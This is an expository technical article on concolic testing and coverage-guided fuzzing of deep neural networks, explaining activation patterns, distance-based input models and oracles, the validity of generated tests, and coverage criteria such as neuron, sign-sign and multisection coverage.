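# Concolic testing and coverage-guided fuzzing of deep neural networks

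## Neural networks as programs to be tested

Concolic testing and coverage-guided fuzzing are software testing methods that researchers adapted to deep neural networks from 2018 on. Both begin with a few inputs, called seeds, whose correct answers the tester already knows. The tester records what happens inside the network as it processes the seeds, then makes new inputs that produce internal behaviour no earlier test did. The new inputs stay close to the seeds, so the correct answer should not change; if the network's answer changes anyway, the tester has found a fault. Concolic testing computes new inputs by giving a solver a set of constraints, while fuzzing makes many random changes and keeps those that produce new internal behaviour.

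### The network as a function

Most of this work concerns classifiers of one kind, the feedforward ReLU network. Such a network takes a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Neuron $l$ in layer $k$ first forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it:

$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_h w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}$$

In the hidden layers (those between input and output) it then applies the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

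$$v_{k,l} = \max(0,\, u_{k,l})$$

The weights $w$ and the biases $b$ come from training and stay fixed during testing. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the label is the index of the neuron with the largest value.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and, for simplicity, no biases. The first hidden layer computes $4x_1 + x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $-x_1 + x_2$. For the input (0, 1), these sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the middle neuron is off and outputs zero. With the example's weights, the sums in the second hidden layer are then 3, −2 and 8, so its middle neuron is also off. The input's activation pattern, the record of which neurons are on and which are off, is therefore on, off, on in both layers.

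While that pattern stays fixed, a neuron that is off contributes nothing and a neuron that is on contributes its sum unchanged, so the ReLUs drop out of the formula. The second hidden layer then outputs $7x_1 + 3x_2$, zero, and $-13x_1 + 8x_2$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, these formulas hold wherever $x_1$ is less than 2/17 of $x_2$. Beyond that line, the middle neuron of the second layer switches on and a different linear formula applies. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that in every ReLU network the inputs sharing one pattern form a convex region, on which the network computes a single linear function. This matters for testing because questions about the network within one region reduce to linear inequalities, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

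The number of regions is a problem because a network with $N$ hidden neurons has up to $2^N$ patterns. That is 64 for the toy network and a number with about 3,000 digits for a network with 10,000 neurons. Most of these patterns never occur. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a network with random weights has on average at most about $N^n/n!$ regions, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates, regardless of depth. They also trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near $N^2/2$ and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions on a slice, compared with a theoretical maximum of $2^{60}$.

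This is a huge reduction, but exhaustive testing is still infeasible because images have far more than two dimensions. For 10,000 neurons and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the same formula still gives roughly $10^{1200}$ patterns. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats covering every pattern as intractable and aims to cover a chosen subset.

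### Finding failures, ruling them out, counting them

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified seed but that the network classifies differently. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and it need not look like an attack. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports a related failure in a self-driving network, which correctly steered left on one image of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

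Testing looks for inputs like these. Finding one proves that the network can fail, but a long search that finds none proves very little, since it may have missed them. A verifier tries either to prove that no violating input exists in a stated region or to return one. Huang and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard even for simple input-output properties, and that the verifiers they surveyed either handled only small networks or computed approximate bounds. Testing scales further because it does not have to prove that no violating input exists.

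Statistical estimation shows roughly how often failures occur. If a network correctly classifies 10,000 random perturbations of a seed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such perturbations fail. That small fraction may still include an adversarial example, which a deliberate search may find in seconds.

### The two methods on ordinary software

Both methods grew up on ordinary programs, and a five-line C function is enough to show what each does well:

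```c
int f(unsigned x, unsigned n) {
    if (x != 0xdeadbeef) return 0;
    while (n > 0) { if (n % 2) ones++; n = n / 2; }
    return 1;
}
```

Line 2 is an example of a rare branch, using the same constant that Pei and colleagues use for this purpose. A random 32-bit `x` gets past it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Line 3 loops through the binary digits of `n` and counts the ones, so every value of `n` takes its own path.

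Concolic testing makes short work of line 2. The idea goes back to 2005, when Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART*, combined random testing with symbolic reasoning about a program's branches. The name (from "concrete" and "symbolic") comes from Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005), in *CUTE*, who extended the approach to programs with pointers. A concolic tool runs the program on some arbitrary input, say `x = 7`, and during the run writes down every branch condition as a formula over the inputs. Joined together, these formulas $\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_m$ make up the path condition, which describes all inputs that follow the same path. The tool then picks one branch $i$, keeps the conditions before it, negates it, and gives the result to a solver:

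$$\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{i-1} \wedge \neg\varphi_i$$

In the example the path condition is just `x != 0xdeadbeef`. Its negation has one solution, and the second run is past line 2.

The concrete run also helps when an expression is too hard for the solver (DART's handled only linear constraints). The tool replaces the expression with the value it had in that run and continues, though it may then miss paths. Godefroid and colleagues tried DART on a toy air-conditioning controller that fails only after two particular 32-bit messages in a row. Random testing has one chance in $2^{64}$ of sending them, while DART needed seven runs and less than a second. DART may never stop, but they prove that if it stops without having found a bug, it has exercised every path and no input triggers the failure.

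Line 3 shows why it may not, at least in any useful time. Thirty-two binary digits give $2^{32}$ paths, and covering them all takes a solver call for each. Real tools therefore use a heuristic to choose which branch to negate next, but which heuristic works best can depend on the program. *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics* (Cha, Hong and colleagues, 2019) reports that the heuristic that did best on the text editor vim did poorly on the XML parser expat, and the one that did best on expat did worse than random choice on vim.

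Fuzzing does not use a solver. The standard example is Google's *american fuzzy lop*, or AFL, which Michal Zalewski originally developed. It keeps a queue of input files, repeatedly mutates each one in turn (flipping bits, adding small integers, deleting blocks) and runs the program on each mutant. If a mutant causes a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier input caused, AFL adds it to the queue for further mutation. The *Technical Details* document of AFL++, AFL's successor, explains that AFL also counts how often each jump occurs, but only in coarse ranges such as 4 to 7 or 8 to 15 times.

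On the five-line function, this works well for line 3 but badly for line 2. Once `x` is right, any change to `n` yields a new path in one run, and because the counts are coarse, AFL would keep at most a few dozen of these inputs, not four billion. But the feedback doesn't help AFL find the right `x`. A mutant that matches three of the four bytes takes the same branch as one that matches none, so AFL discards both.

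How much the feedback helps depends on the program. AFL++'s developers report a test on the Unix tool `patch`, starting from a dummy text file, in which a long session of blind mutation reached 265 distinct jumps and AFL's full method reached 2,597. This is their own measurement on a single program, but a tenfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *LEGION* (Liu, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) treats concolic testing and fuzzing as complementary, for much the reason the five-line function suggests. A solver can find an input that passes a narrow condition, and mutating that input can then explore the code behind it with little computation.

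### What changes when the program is a network

Concolic testing and coverage-guided fuzzing both rely on branches, and the code of a neural network has almost none. Every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tested, a single random input exercised 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Code coverage is therefore useless here, so researchers turned to the neurons instead. They treat a ReLU switching on or off as a branch and an activation pattern as a path.

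Treating neurons as branches works well for the solver, since every condition along such a path is linear. It is less well justified as a way to find faults, because a programmer writes a branch when two cases call for different treatment, and nobody wrote the neurons that way. Whether a tester learns anything about faults by activating one more neuron is an empirical question.

The C function has two inputs, whereas an image classifier can take tens of thousands of pixel values. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that concolic testing should work well at this scale because random testing can explore too little of the input space and full symbolic execution has too many activation patterns to cover, while a concrete run can direct the solver to one pattern at a time.

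Testing a network also requires a definition of failure. AFL looks for crashes and hangs, but a network does not crash or hang. It returns a label for every input, including pure noise, and no written specification states which label is right. People can label the test inputs by hand, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as costly and labour-intensive. Testers usually assume instead that an input close enough to a seed should have the same label as the seed. Another option is differential testing, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes as a pseudo-oracle. It runs several networks trained for the same task and flags the inputs on which they disagree. This requires more than one network and misses any mistake that all of them share.

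### From DeepXplore to the tools of 2018

Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers 89 papers up to April 2025, trace the field to 2017, the year of DeepXplore. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. It used gradient ascent to generate images that activated new neurons and made several networks disagree. DeepGauge soon refined the coverage measure, and DeepCover borrowed a criterion from safety-critical software and used linear programming to find inputs. In 2018 Sun and colleagues presented DeepConcolic as the first concolic tester for neural networks. Fuzzers appeared at about the same time, including DeepHunter, which according to *RobOT* (2021) mutates randomly selected seeds using DeepGauge's measures as a guide.

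Testing follows much the same order with any tool. The tester first defines an input model, which specifies the legitimate test inputs (most often everything within a given distance of a seed), and an oracle, which specifies which outputs are wrong. The next step is to set a coverage goal, a list of internal behaviours that the test suite should exercise. The tester then generates inputs by solving or mutation and totals the computation used, which grows quickly when every input requires its own optimisation problem. Eventually the tester has to stop, usually without proof that the search was close to full coverage or had found every failure, and decide what to conclude about the network from the collected tests.

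## Setting the input model and the oracle

Testers usually define both the input model and the oracle by distance from a labelled example. The meaning of a failure therefore depends on how they measure that distance and what limit they set.

### Three ways to measure a change

Take an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Three norms are in common use:

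$$\|x'-x\|_0 = \text{number of pixels } i \text{ with } x'_i \neq x_i$$

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

Suppose a four-pixel image changes from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40) to (0.23, 0.50, 0.86, 0.40). The differences are 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0. Two pixels changed, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$, and the L-infinity distance is the largest single change, 0.04.

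A norm ball contains every input within a fixed distance, the radius, of a seed. L0 counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes, so an L0 ball of radius 2 around this image includes the altered copy but also any copy with two pixels turned fully black or white. L0 suits specks and dead pixels. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.04 allows all four pixels to shift by 0.04 but no pixel to shift by 0.05, which suits faint noise or a slight change in exposure. L2 limits the combined size of the changes, so a radius of 0.05 allows one pixel to change by 0.05 or all four by 0.025.

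Sun and colleagues write that there is no conclusion yet on the best distance metric, and the five tools they compare use four different ones. Their own results vary a lot by metric. When DeepConcolic tried to activate as many neurons as possible in a network for handwritten digits, 13.93% of its tests were adversarial examples under L-infinity and 0.53% under L0. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the rate was higher under L0 (5.59%) than under L-infinity (0.79%). DeepConcolic also uses a different search method for each norm, so the norm alone may not explain these differences.

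It does so because of what a linear program can express. A linear program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and DeepConcolic uses one to find the closest input with a wanted activation pattern. Under L-infinity, "no pixel changes by more than $d$" becomes two linear inequalities per pixel:

$$x'_i - x_i \le d, \qquad x_i - x'_i \le d$$

The L-infinity constraint takes two linear inequalities per pixel, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel digit, and the solver can treat $d$ as one more unknown and minimise it. The L2 constraint squares the unknowns, so no finite set of linear inequalities describes it exactly, and it needs a quadratic solver rather than a linear program. L0 requires a yes-or-no choice about whether each pixel changes, so DeepConcolic passes it to a separate global optimisation method.

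### When a test is valid and when it fails

Sun and colleagues start from a set $O$ of inputs that they assume the network classifies correctly, such as the training set. A test $t'$ is valid if some $t$ in $O$ satisfies

$$\|t - t'\| \le b$$

for a chosen radius $b$. Write $O(t')$ for the member of $O$ nearest to $t'$. The test fails if the network gives $t'$ and $O(t')$ different labels.

The validity rule measures distance from $O$, not from the input that the tool last changed. DeepConcolic builds new tests from earlier ones, so a series of small changes could otherwise lead far from any input with a known label.

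The failure rule can give wrong results because it compares two outputs of the same network. If the network misclassifies $O(t')$, a test misclassified the same way passes, and a correctly classified test fails. Keeping only correctly classified inputs in $O$ prevents this. A large $b$ also causes trouble, because a test may then lie within $b$ of two examples from different classes, and a tiny difference in distance determines which label the rule treats as correct.

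Sun and colleagues set the distance limit for collecting adversarial examples at 0.3 in L-infinity and 100 pixels in L0. They do not report checking whether people would still give the original label at those distances.

With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, a white digit on a black background should stay legible, since at worst the strokes darken to 0.7 and the background brightens to 0.3. In a low-contrast photograph, where the pixel values of an object and its surroundings all lie within 0.6 of each other, changes of at most 0.3 can turn the whole area into a uniform grey that nobody could label. The ball around such a photograph therefore contains images that no longer have the seed's label. The L0 limit of a hundred pixels is also generous. It covers about 13% of a handwritten digit image, or a 10-by-10 block, which is enough to draw the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8.

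This doubt concerns failures near the limit, and it doesn't prove that the failures they found are spurious. The linear program minimises the change, and their closest adversarial examples differ from a labelled image by 1/255 in L-infinity, the smallest step an 8-bit pixel can take, or by a single pixel in L0. A person would hardly notice either change.

### DeepConcolic's settings in practice

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of DeepConcolic with a tighter default, which rejects any input more than 1/4 away from the original. But in one of the tutorial's runs on sensor data, with no other limit on the command line, the tool rejected an input at distance 0.21 as too far away. A tester should therefore check which limit is in force.

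The tool also sets a minimum change, because a linear program that minimises distance tends to return an input almost identical to the one it started from. The minimum pushes the new input further into the ball. For images, the minimum is 1/255 plus a random amount of up to 1/10, which the tool draws anew for each linear program. This averages about 0.054, so five average steps in the same direction would exceed the threshold of 1/4.

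The last setting is an optional filter that rejects unusual inputs, which Berthier and colleagues demonstrate on smartphone sensor recordings. Each recording is a list of 561 numbers, from which the network classifies the person's activity, such as walking, sitting or lying down. Sensor features constrain each other (an average cannot exceed the maximum, for example), whereas any combination of pixel values is an image. A norm ball does not enforce the constraints between sensor features.

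The filter uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density of training inputs around a new input with the density around its nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 means that the two densities are similar. In the tutorial's example, the filter stores 3,000 training inputs and rejects a test whose factor exceeds 1.5. By default, it treats inputs as vectors and measures closeness by the angle between them, ignoring their magnitude. An image at half brightness points in the same direction as the original, so the default filter would not detect the dimming.

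### Alternatives to the norm ball

Some changes that a person would ignore fall far outside any reasonable norm ball. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the left leaves it the same digit, but pixels along the edges of its strokes switch between black and white. The L-infinity distance is then close to 1, and the L0 distance is dozens of pixels.

An input model can list permitted transformations, such as rotating an image by up to 10 degrees or brightening it by up to 20%. DeepXplore uses three, which change the lighting of the whole image, cover a patch (occlusion), or alter small squares (blackout). DeepHunter adds rules on which transformations can be combined. The tester still has to assume that a transformation preserves the label, and this assumption can fail if the limits are too wide, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

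Another option is to learn from the training data what a plausible input looks like. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the other rebuilds the image from it. After training on the classifier's data, the VAE rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the probability it assigns to rebuilding an image can serve as a validity score.

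To set the cut-off, they feed the VAE images that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothing when the task is reading digits, and choose the value that best separates these from real digits. They also build the score into test generation. Where DeepXplore's gradient ascent maximises a goal $f(x)$, their version maximises

$$f(x) + \lambda\, p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the VAE's score and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search keeps a test only if it exposes an error and scores above the cut-off. From the same 200 seeds per dataset, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as plain DeepXplore on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on photographs of house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. The same VAE guided the search and judged the results, however, so the gain is partly built in.

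A tester can also change the latent vector directly and rebuild an image from it. Latent-space combinatorial testing divides each latent coordinate into intervals and requires tests that cover every combination of intervals for, say, any two coordinates. With ten coordinates and five intervals each, there are nearly 10 million full combinations but only 1,125 pairwise ones, and each image covers 45 of those. The resulting images can be far from every seed, which broadens the search but leaves the tester without a nearby seed whose label can be reused.

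### How many generated tests are invalid

Dola and colleagues applied their VAE-based validity check to tests that three existing tools generated for eight classifiers, four for handwritten digits and four for house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz, a fuzzer that adds faint noise to pixels, each started from 500 seeds per dataset. DeepConcolic started from one seed and ran for up to 12 hours. On average, the VAE classified 42% of the tests as invalid. The invalid share for DeepXplore on digits was over 90% with occlusion and under 1% with blackout. The invalid share for DLFuzz was 36% to 46% on three of the digit networks and under 1% on the fourth.

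The VAE rejected every test that DeepConcolic produced. However, the tool was run with global optimisation, the method it uses for L0, so little can be inferred about inputs from the linear program.

Invalid tests also inflate coverage, so a tester who looked only at coverage would mistake them for an improvement. On one small digit-recognition network, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding its first 100 invalid tests raised this to 80.8%.

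A low VAE score means that an image is unlike the training data, but people may still be able to read it. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested whether people could read generated images. They ran five tools until each had produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers, aiming each time for a 5 that the network misread. Each image went to two of the 220 assessors, who labelled the digit or marked the image as not a digit. They excluded images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. The table gives the share of images that people could read and, among those, the share that still showed a 5.

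| Tool | What it changes | Digits: readable | Digits: still a 5 | House numbers: readable | House numbers: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | light, patches, squares | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | faint noise on pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | the latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of an image generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
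| DeepJanus | control points of a line drawing | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Unreadable images are a smaller problem than images whose correct label has changed. Most of the house-number images Sinvad generated looked like proper house numbers, but 91% of the readable ones no longer showed a 5. The oracle counted these as failures, although the network may well have classified them correctly.

DLFuzz's input model is the closest to a norm ball. The original label remained correct for almost all of its handwritten digits but only half of its house numbers. Some of the house-number photographs were probably already hard to read, since they are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a faint change never alters the correct label. The study used a single digit class, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

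Riccio and Tonella also compared people's judgements with those of two automatic validators, SelfOracle and the check that Dola and colleagues used. Overall, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. But of 99 DLFuzz digits that both human assessors could read, Dola and colleagues' check rejected 59, while SelfOracle rejected none. The training images have pure black backgrounds, which a little noise turns grey. Many of the tests behind the 42% figure were therefore probably legible to a person.

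Validators can also be too lenient. Both validators accepted all 20 of Sinvad's images for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. The assessors agreed on only ten of those images, and judged that four of the ten showed no real object. The VAEs had learned such varied textures and edges that they could reconstruct nearly any image.

### Why keep the norm ball

The alternatives to a norm ball also have problems. A VAE is another trained network with its own errors, and whether it accepts an input depends on which images the tester used to set the cut-off. It can also fail badly on some data. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers higher scores than its training photographs, and they chose their datasets to avoid this.

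A norm ball is an exact criterion, so two testers with the same labelled inputs, norm and radius will always agree on which tests are valid. The check also takes little computation. Comparing a digit with all 60,000 images in the MNIST training set takes about 47 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. A verifier can work on the same ball, so one team can search it for failures while another tries to prove that it contains none. However, results from different tools are comparable only if the norm and radius match, and in published comparisons they do not always match.

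The sensible approach is to use the ball as the formal definition and check a sample of the failures by eye. A tester who cares about rotation or lighting can add each as a separate input model with its own limits and results.

### Signs of a bad radius

If the radius is too small, the search finds few adversarial examples, and the network looks better than it is. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the closest adversarial examples under L-infinity for two of the three coverage goals were at distances of about 0.08 and 0.12. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the search would have found none for either goal.

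The tool's log often shows earlier signs, such as repeated rejections for distance, linear programs with no solution, and coverage that stops rising. Berthier and colleagues show one run on the sensor data in which 100 attempts to activate more neurons produced no tests. They conclude that no suitable input exists in the ball. However, each linear program rules out only inputs that share a particular activation pattern in the earlier layers, so an input with another pattern might still work.

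Such signs can also come from a coverage goal that no input can reach, or from too few seeds. In another sensor-data run, under L0, the tool stopped after 30 attempts from one seed without producing any tests. With 100 seeds and the same distance setting, it produced 111 tests. Adding seeds is therefore worth trying before widening the ball.

If the radius is too large, the search reports many failures near the limit that people either cannot label or label as the network did. This becomes clear only when people inspect the failures. To check for it, the tester can record each failure's distance from its nearest labelled input, group the failures into distance bands, and show people a sample from each band without revealing the original label. The tester can then discard the bands where that label no longer holds. DeepConcolic generates tests separately from judging them, so a stricter limit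 can be applied to its saved tests without a new search.

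## Choosing a coverage goal

With the input model and the oracle in place, the tester chooses a coverage goal. Each internal behaviour that it lists is a coverage requirement, and coverage is the share of requirements that the test suite satisfies. For a set of requirements $\mathfrak{R}$ and a test suite $\mathcal{T}$, Sun and colleagues define it as

$$M(\mathfrak{R}, \mathcal{T}) = \frac{|\{r \in \mathfrak{R} : \mathcal{T} \text{ satisfies } r\}|}{|\mathfrak{R}|}$$

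A coverage criterion is a rule that produces a list of requirements for a test suite. A typical requirement is that some test, or pair of tests, produces a certain behaviour. Measuring coverage therefore only requires running the tests and checking the recorded neuron values. The same test suite can score 100% under one criterion and close to zero under another, so a coverage figure means little unless the criterion is stated.

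The criteria below all concern neuron values. DeepConcolic also supports Lipschitz coverage, which concerns how fast those values can change with the input.

### Neuron coverage has two meanings

Neuron coverage requires at least one test that activates each hidden neuron. In DeepConcolic, a neuron is active when its weighted sum $u$, before the ReLU, is zero or more:

$$\exists x:\; u_{k,l}[x] \ge 0$$

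DeepXplore looks at the neuron's output instead and compares it with a threshold $t$ that the tester chooses. Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as examples:

$$\exists x:\; v_{k,l}[x] > t$$

The toy network from the first section shows the difference. The input (0, 1) gives its six hidden neurons the sums 1, −2, 1, 3, −2 and 8, and the input (1, 0) gives them 4, 0, −1, 8, 12 and −4. These two tests reach 100% coverage under DeepConcolic's definition, but only five neurons out of six, or 83%, under DeepXplore's with a threshold of 0.5. They miss the second neuron, whose sum is $-2x_2$. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, that sum is never positive, so no further test can raise coverage under DeepXplore's definition.

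On real networks the gap can be much wider. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small convolutional network, on the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2, 30.95% at 0.5 and 23.81% at 0.75. Neuron coverage figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition and threshold.

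### Sign-sign coverage

Neuron coverage treats every neuron in isolation. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a criterion that also reflects how neurons affect each other, and adapted one from ordinary software called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. NASA developed MC/DC, and avionics guidance uses it for the most critical software. Take their example of a decision with three conditions:

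$$((a > 3) \lor (b = 0)) \land (c \neq 4)$$

MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here. With $a = 5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the decision is true, and lowering $a$ to 2 makes it false. Changing $b$ to 0 then makes it true again, and then changing $c$ to 4 makes it false.

In a network, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. Write $s_{k,i}(x)$ for whether neuron $i$ in layer $k$ is on or off for input $x$. Sign-sign coverage has one requirement for each pair of neurons $(i, j)$ in adjacent layers, which is that two tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ exist with

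$$s_{k,i}(x_1) \neq s_{k,i}(x_2), \qquad s_{k+1,j}(x_1) \neq s_{k+1,j}(x_2)$$

$$s_{k,h}(x_1) = s_{k,h}(x_2) \quad \text{for every } h \neq i$$

In words, neuron $i$ switches, no other neuron in its layer does, and neuron $j$ in the next layer switches too.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this on the toy network, now allowing negative inputs, with the tests (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). From the first test to the second, the sums in the first hidden layer change from 0.4, 0 and −0.1 to −1, 2 and −1. A sum of exactly zero counts as on, so only the first neuron switches. The first neuron of the second layer goes from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so the two tests cover this pair of neurons.

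However, it was the middle neuron in the first layer, not the first, that switched the second-layer neuron off. The second-layer sum is $2v_1 - 7v_2 + v_3$, where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the outputs of the first layer. Switching the first neuron off lowers the sum only from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The rest of the fall comes from the middle neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign. This can't happen in MC/DC, because a condition that stays true hasn't changed at all. Sign-sign coverage fixes only the signs of the other neurons, so it is weaker evidence of an independent effect than MC/DC, on which it is modelled.

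Sun and colleagues define three variants, called value-sign, sign-value and value-value coverage, that replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value. The tester decides what counts as large. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the decision neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They describe these settings as experimental.

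### Boundary and multisection coverage

DeepGauge's criteria use the training data as a reference. The tester runs the training set through the network and records the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $h$ that each neuron takes. Neuron boundary coverage then has two requirements per neuron, one for each end of the range:

$$\exists x:\; u_{k,i}[x] > h_{k,i} \qquad\qquad \exists x:\; u_{k,i}[x] < l_{k,i}$$

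A variant called strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper one. k-multisection coverage stays inside the range. It divides the range into $k$ equal sections and requires a test in each of them, so for $j = 1, \dots, k$:

$$\exists x:\; l + (j-1)\,\frac{h-l}{k} \;\le\; v[x] \;\le\; l + j\,\frac{h-l}{k}$$

According to Guo and colleagues, different ranges of a neuron's output correspond to different functions of the neuron. Multisection coverage measures how much of a neuron's usual range the tests exercise, and boundary coverage measures how often they push its output outside the range seen in training.

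The choice between sums and outputs also matters for boundary coverage. A ReLU neuron that was off for even one training image has a lowest output of zero, and no input can push its output below that. Most of the lower requirements may therefore be impossible to meet if coverage is measured on outputs. DeepConcolic avoids this problem by setting its bounds on the sums. When Usman and colleagues tested LeNet-5, a larger digit network, on the standard images, boundary coverage was 0.58% and the upper-only variant 1.16%. The upper-only variant has half as many requirements, so both figures correspond to the same number of requirements met, and no test went below a lower bound.

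### Criteria without a list

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, a fuzzer for neural networks, dispense with the list of requirements. Their tool stores a vector of activations $a(x)$ for every input it keeps. A new input counts as new coverage if its vector is farther than a chosen distance $L$ from every stored one:

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{T}} \|a(x) - a(x')\|_2 > L$$

The check would be useless without the distance, since almost any new input gives a slightly different vector. The tool doesn't have to store every neuron's value. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results using only the values from the last layer or the one before it. They wanted a measure that takes little compute and works on any architecture, and they object that sign-sign coverage depends on ReLUs and on clearly separated layers, which many modern networks lack.

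NLC, short for NeuraL Coverage, measures how widely the neurons in each layer vary across the test suite and how far they vary together. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of coverage criteria for language models, describe it as a sum of absolute covariances over all pairs of neurons in each layer:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(n_i - \mathbb{E}[n_i])(n_j - \mathbb{E}[n_j])\big]\big|$$

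Here $n_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test suite. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four tests give the outputs (1, 0), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 2). Each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0, so the score is 2. If the tests instead give (1, 0) twice and (3, 2) twice, the variances are still 1, but the covariance is also 1 and is counted twice, so the score is 4. The second suite scores higher even though it produces only two combinations of outputs instead of four, because the score increases when the neurons' outputs vary together.

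Adding a test can also lower the score, whereas it can never lower the percentage for any of the criteria with a list. For example, adding a fifth test with the average outputs (2, 1) to the first suite lowers its score from 2 to 1.6. A variant called NLC+ keeps a test only if it enlarges the covariance matrix, but Ren and colleagues note that its result depends on the order of the tests.

### How long the lists are

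Take two adjacent hidden layers, one with 100 neurons and one with 50.

| Criterion | One requirement concerns | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | a neuron | 150 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | one end of a neuron's range | 300 |
| Sign-sign coverage | a pair of neurons in adjacent layers | 100 × 50 = 5,000 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | one section of a neuron's range | 150 × 1,000 = 150,000 |
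| Every activation pattern | an on-off pattern of all the neurons | up to $2^{150}$, about $10^{45}$ |
| TensorFuzz, NLC | (no list) | no fixed number |

A longer list is not always harder to complete. A single ordinary image lands in one section for nearly all of the 150 neurons, so it can satisfy about 150 multisection requirements at once, though complete coverage still takes at least 1,000 tests. Sign-sign coverage needs pairs of tests between which exactly one of the 100 neurons in the first layer switches, and two ordinary images usually differ in many more. On all five networks that Usman and colleagues measured, the standard test images covered a larger share of the multisection list than of the sign-sign list. For LeNet-1 the figures were 60.23% and 5.77%. (For sign-sign coverage they grouped neurons into feature maps, the blocks of neurons in a convolutional layer that apply the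 same filter, because pairing single neurons in a large network gives too long a list.)

Sun and colleagues shorten the sign-sign list differently. For each decision neuron, they keep only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights, reasoning that these probably influence it most. In the example, this leaves 500 requirements instead of 5,000. On their digit networks, the short and full lists gave similar coverage.

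Coverage can be counted in two ways even under one criterion. Usman and colleagues count each section as a requirement, as in the table, while Sun and colleagues count a neuron as covered only when tests have hit all its sections. A suite that hits 999 of the 1,000 sections of every neuron scores 99.9% by the first method and zero by the second.

### Which criteria imply which

Sun and colleagues call criterion A weaker than criterion B if complete coverage of B guarantees complete coverage of A. They place neuron coverage at the bottom of their diagram of these relations. Complete sign-sign coverage guarantees complete neuron coverage because a neuron that switches on or off between two tests must be on in one of them. Complete multisection coverage with two or more sections also guarantees it, because an output in the top section must be positive (unless the neuron's output was always zero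 in training). Both guarantees assume that a neuron counts as active whenever its output is above zero. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron whose training outputs peak at 0.5 can have a test in every section and still never count as active.

Sign-value and value-value coverage are higher in the hierarchy, and each implies both multisection and boundary coverage. The criterion at the top requires every activation pattern that can occur. It implies sign-sign coverage, because a suite with every possible pattern contains every possible pair of patterns.

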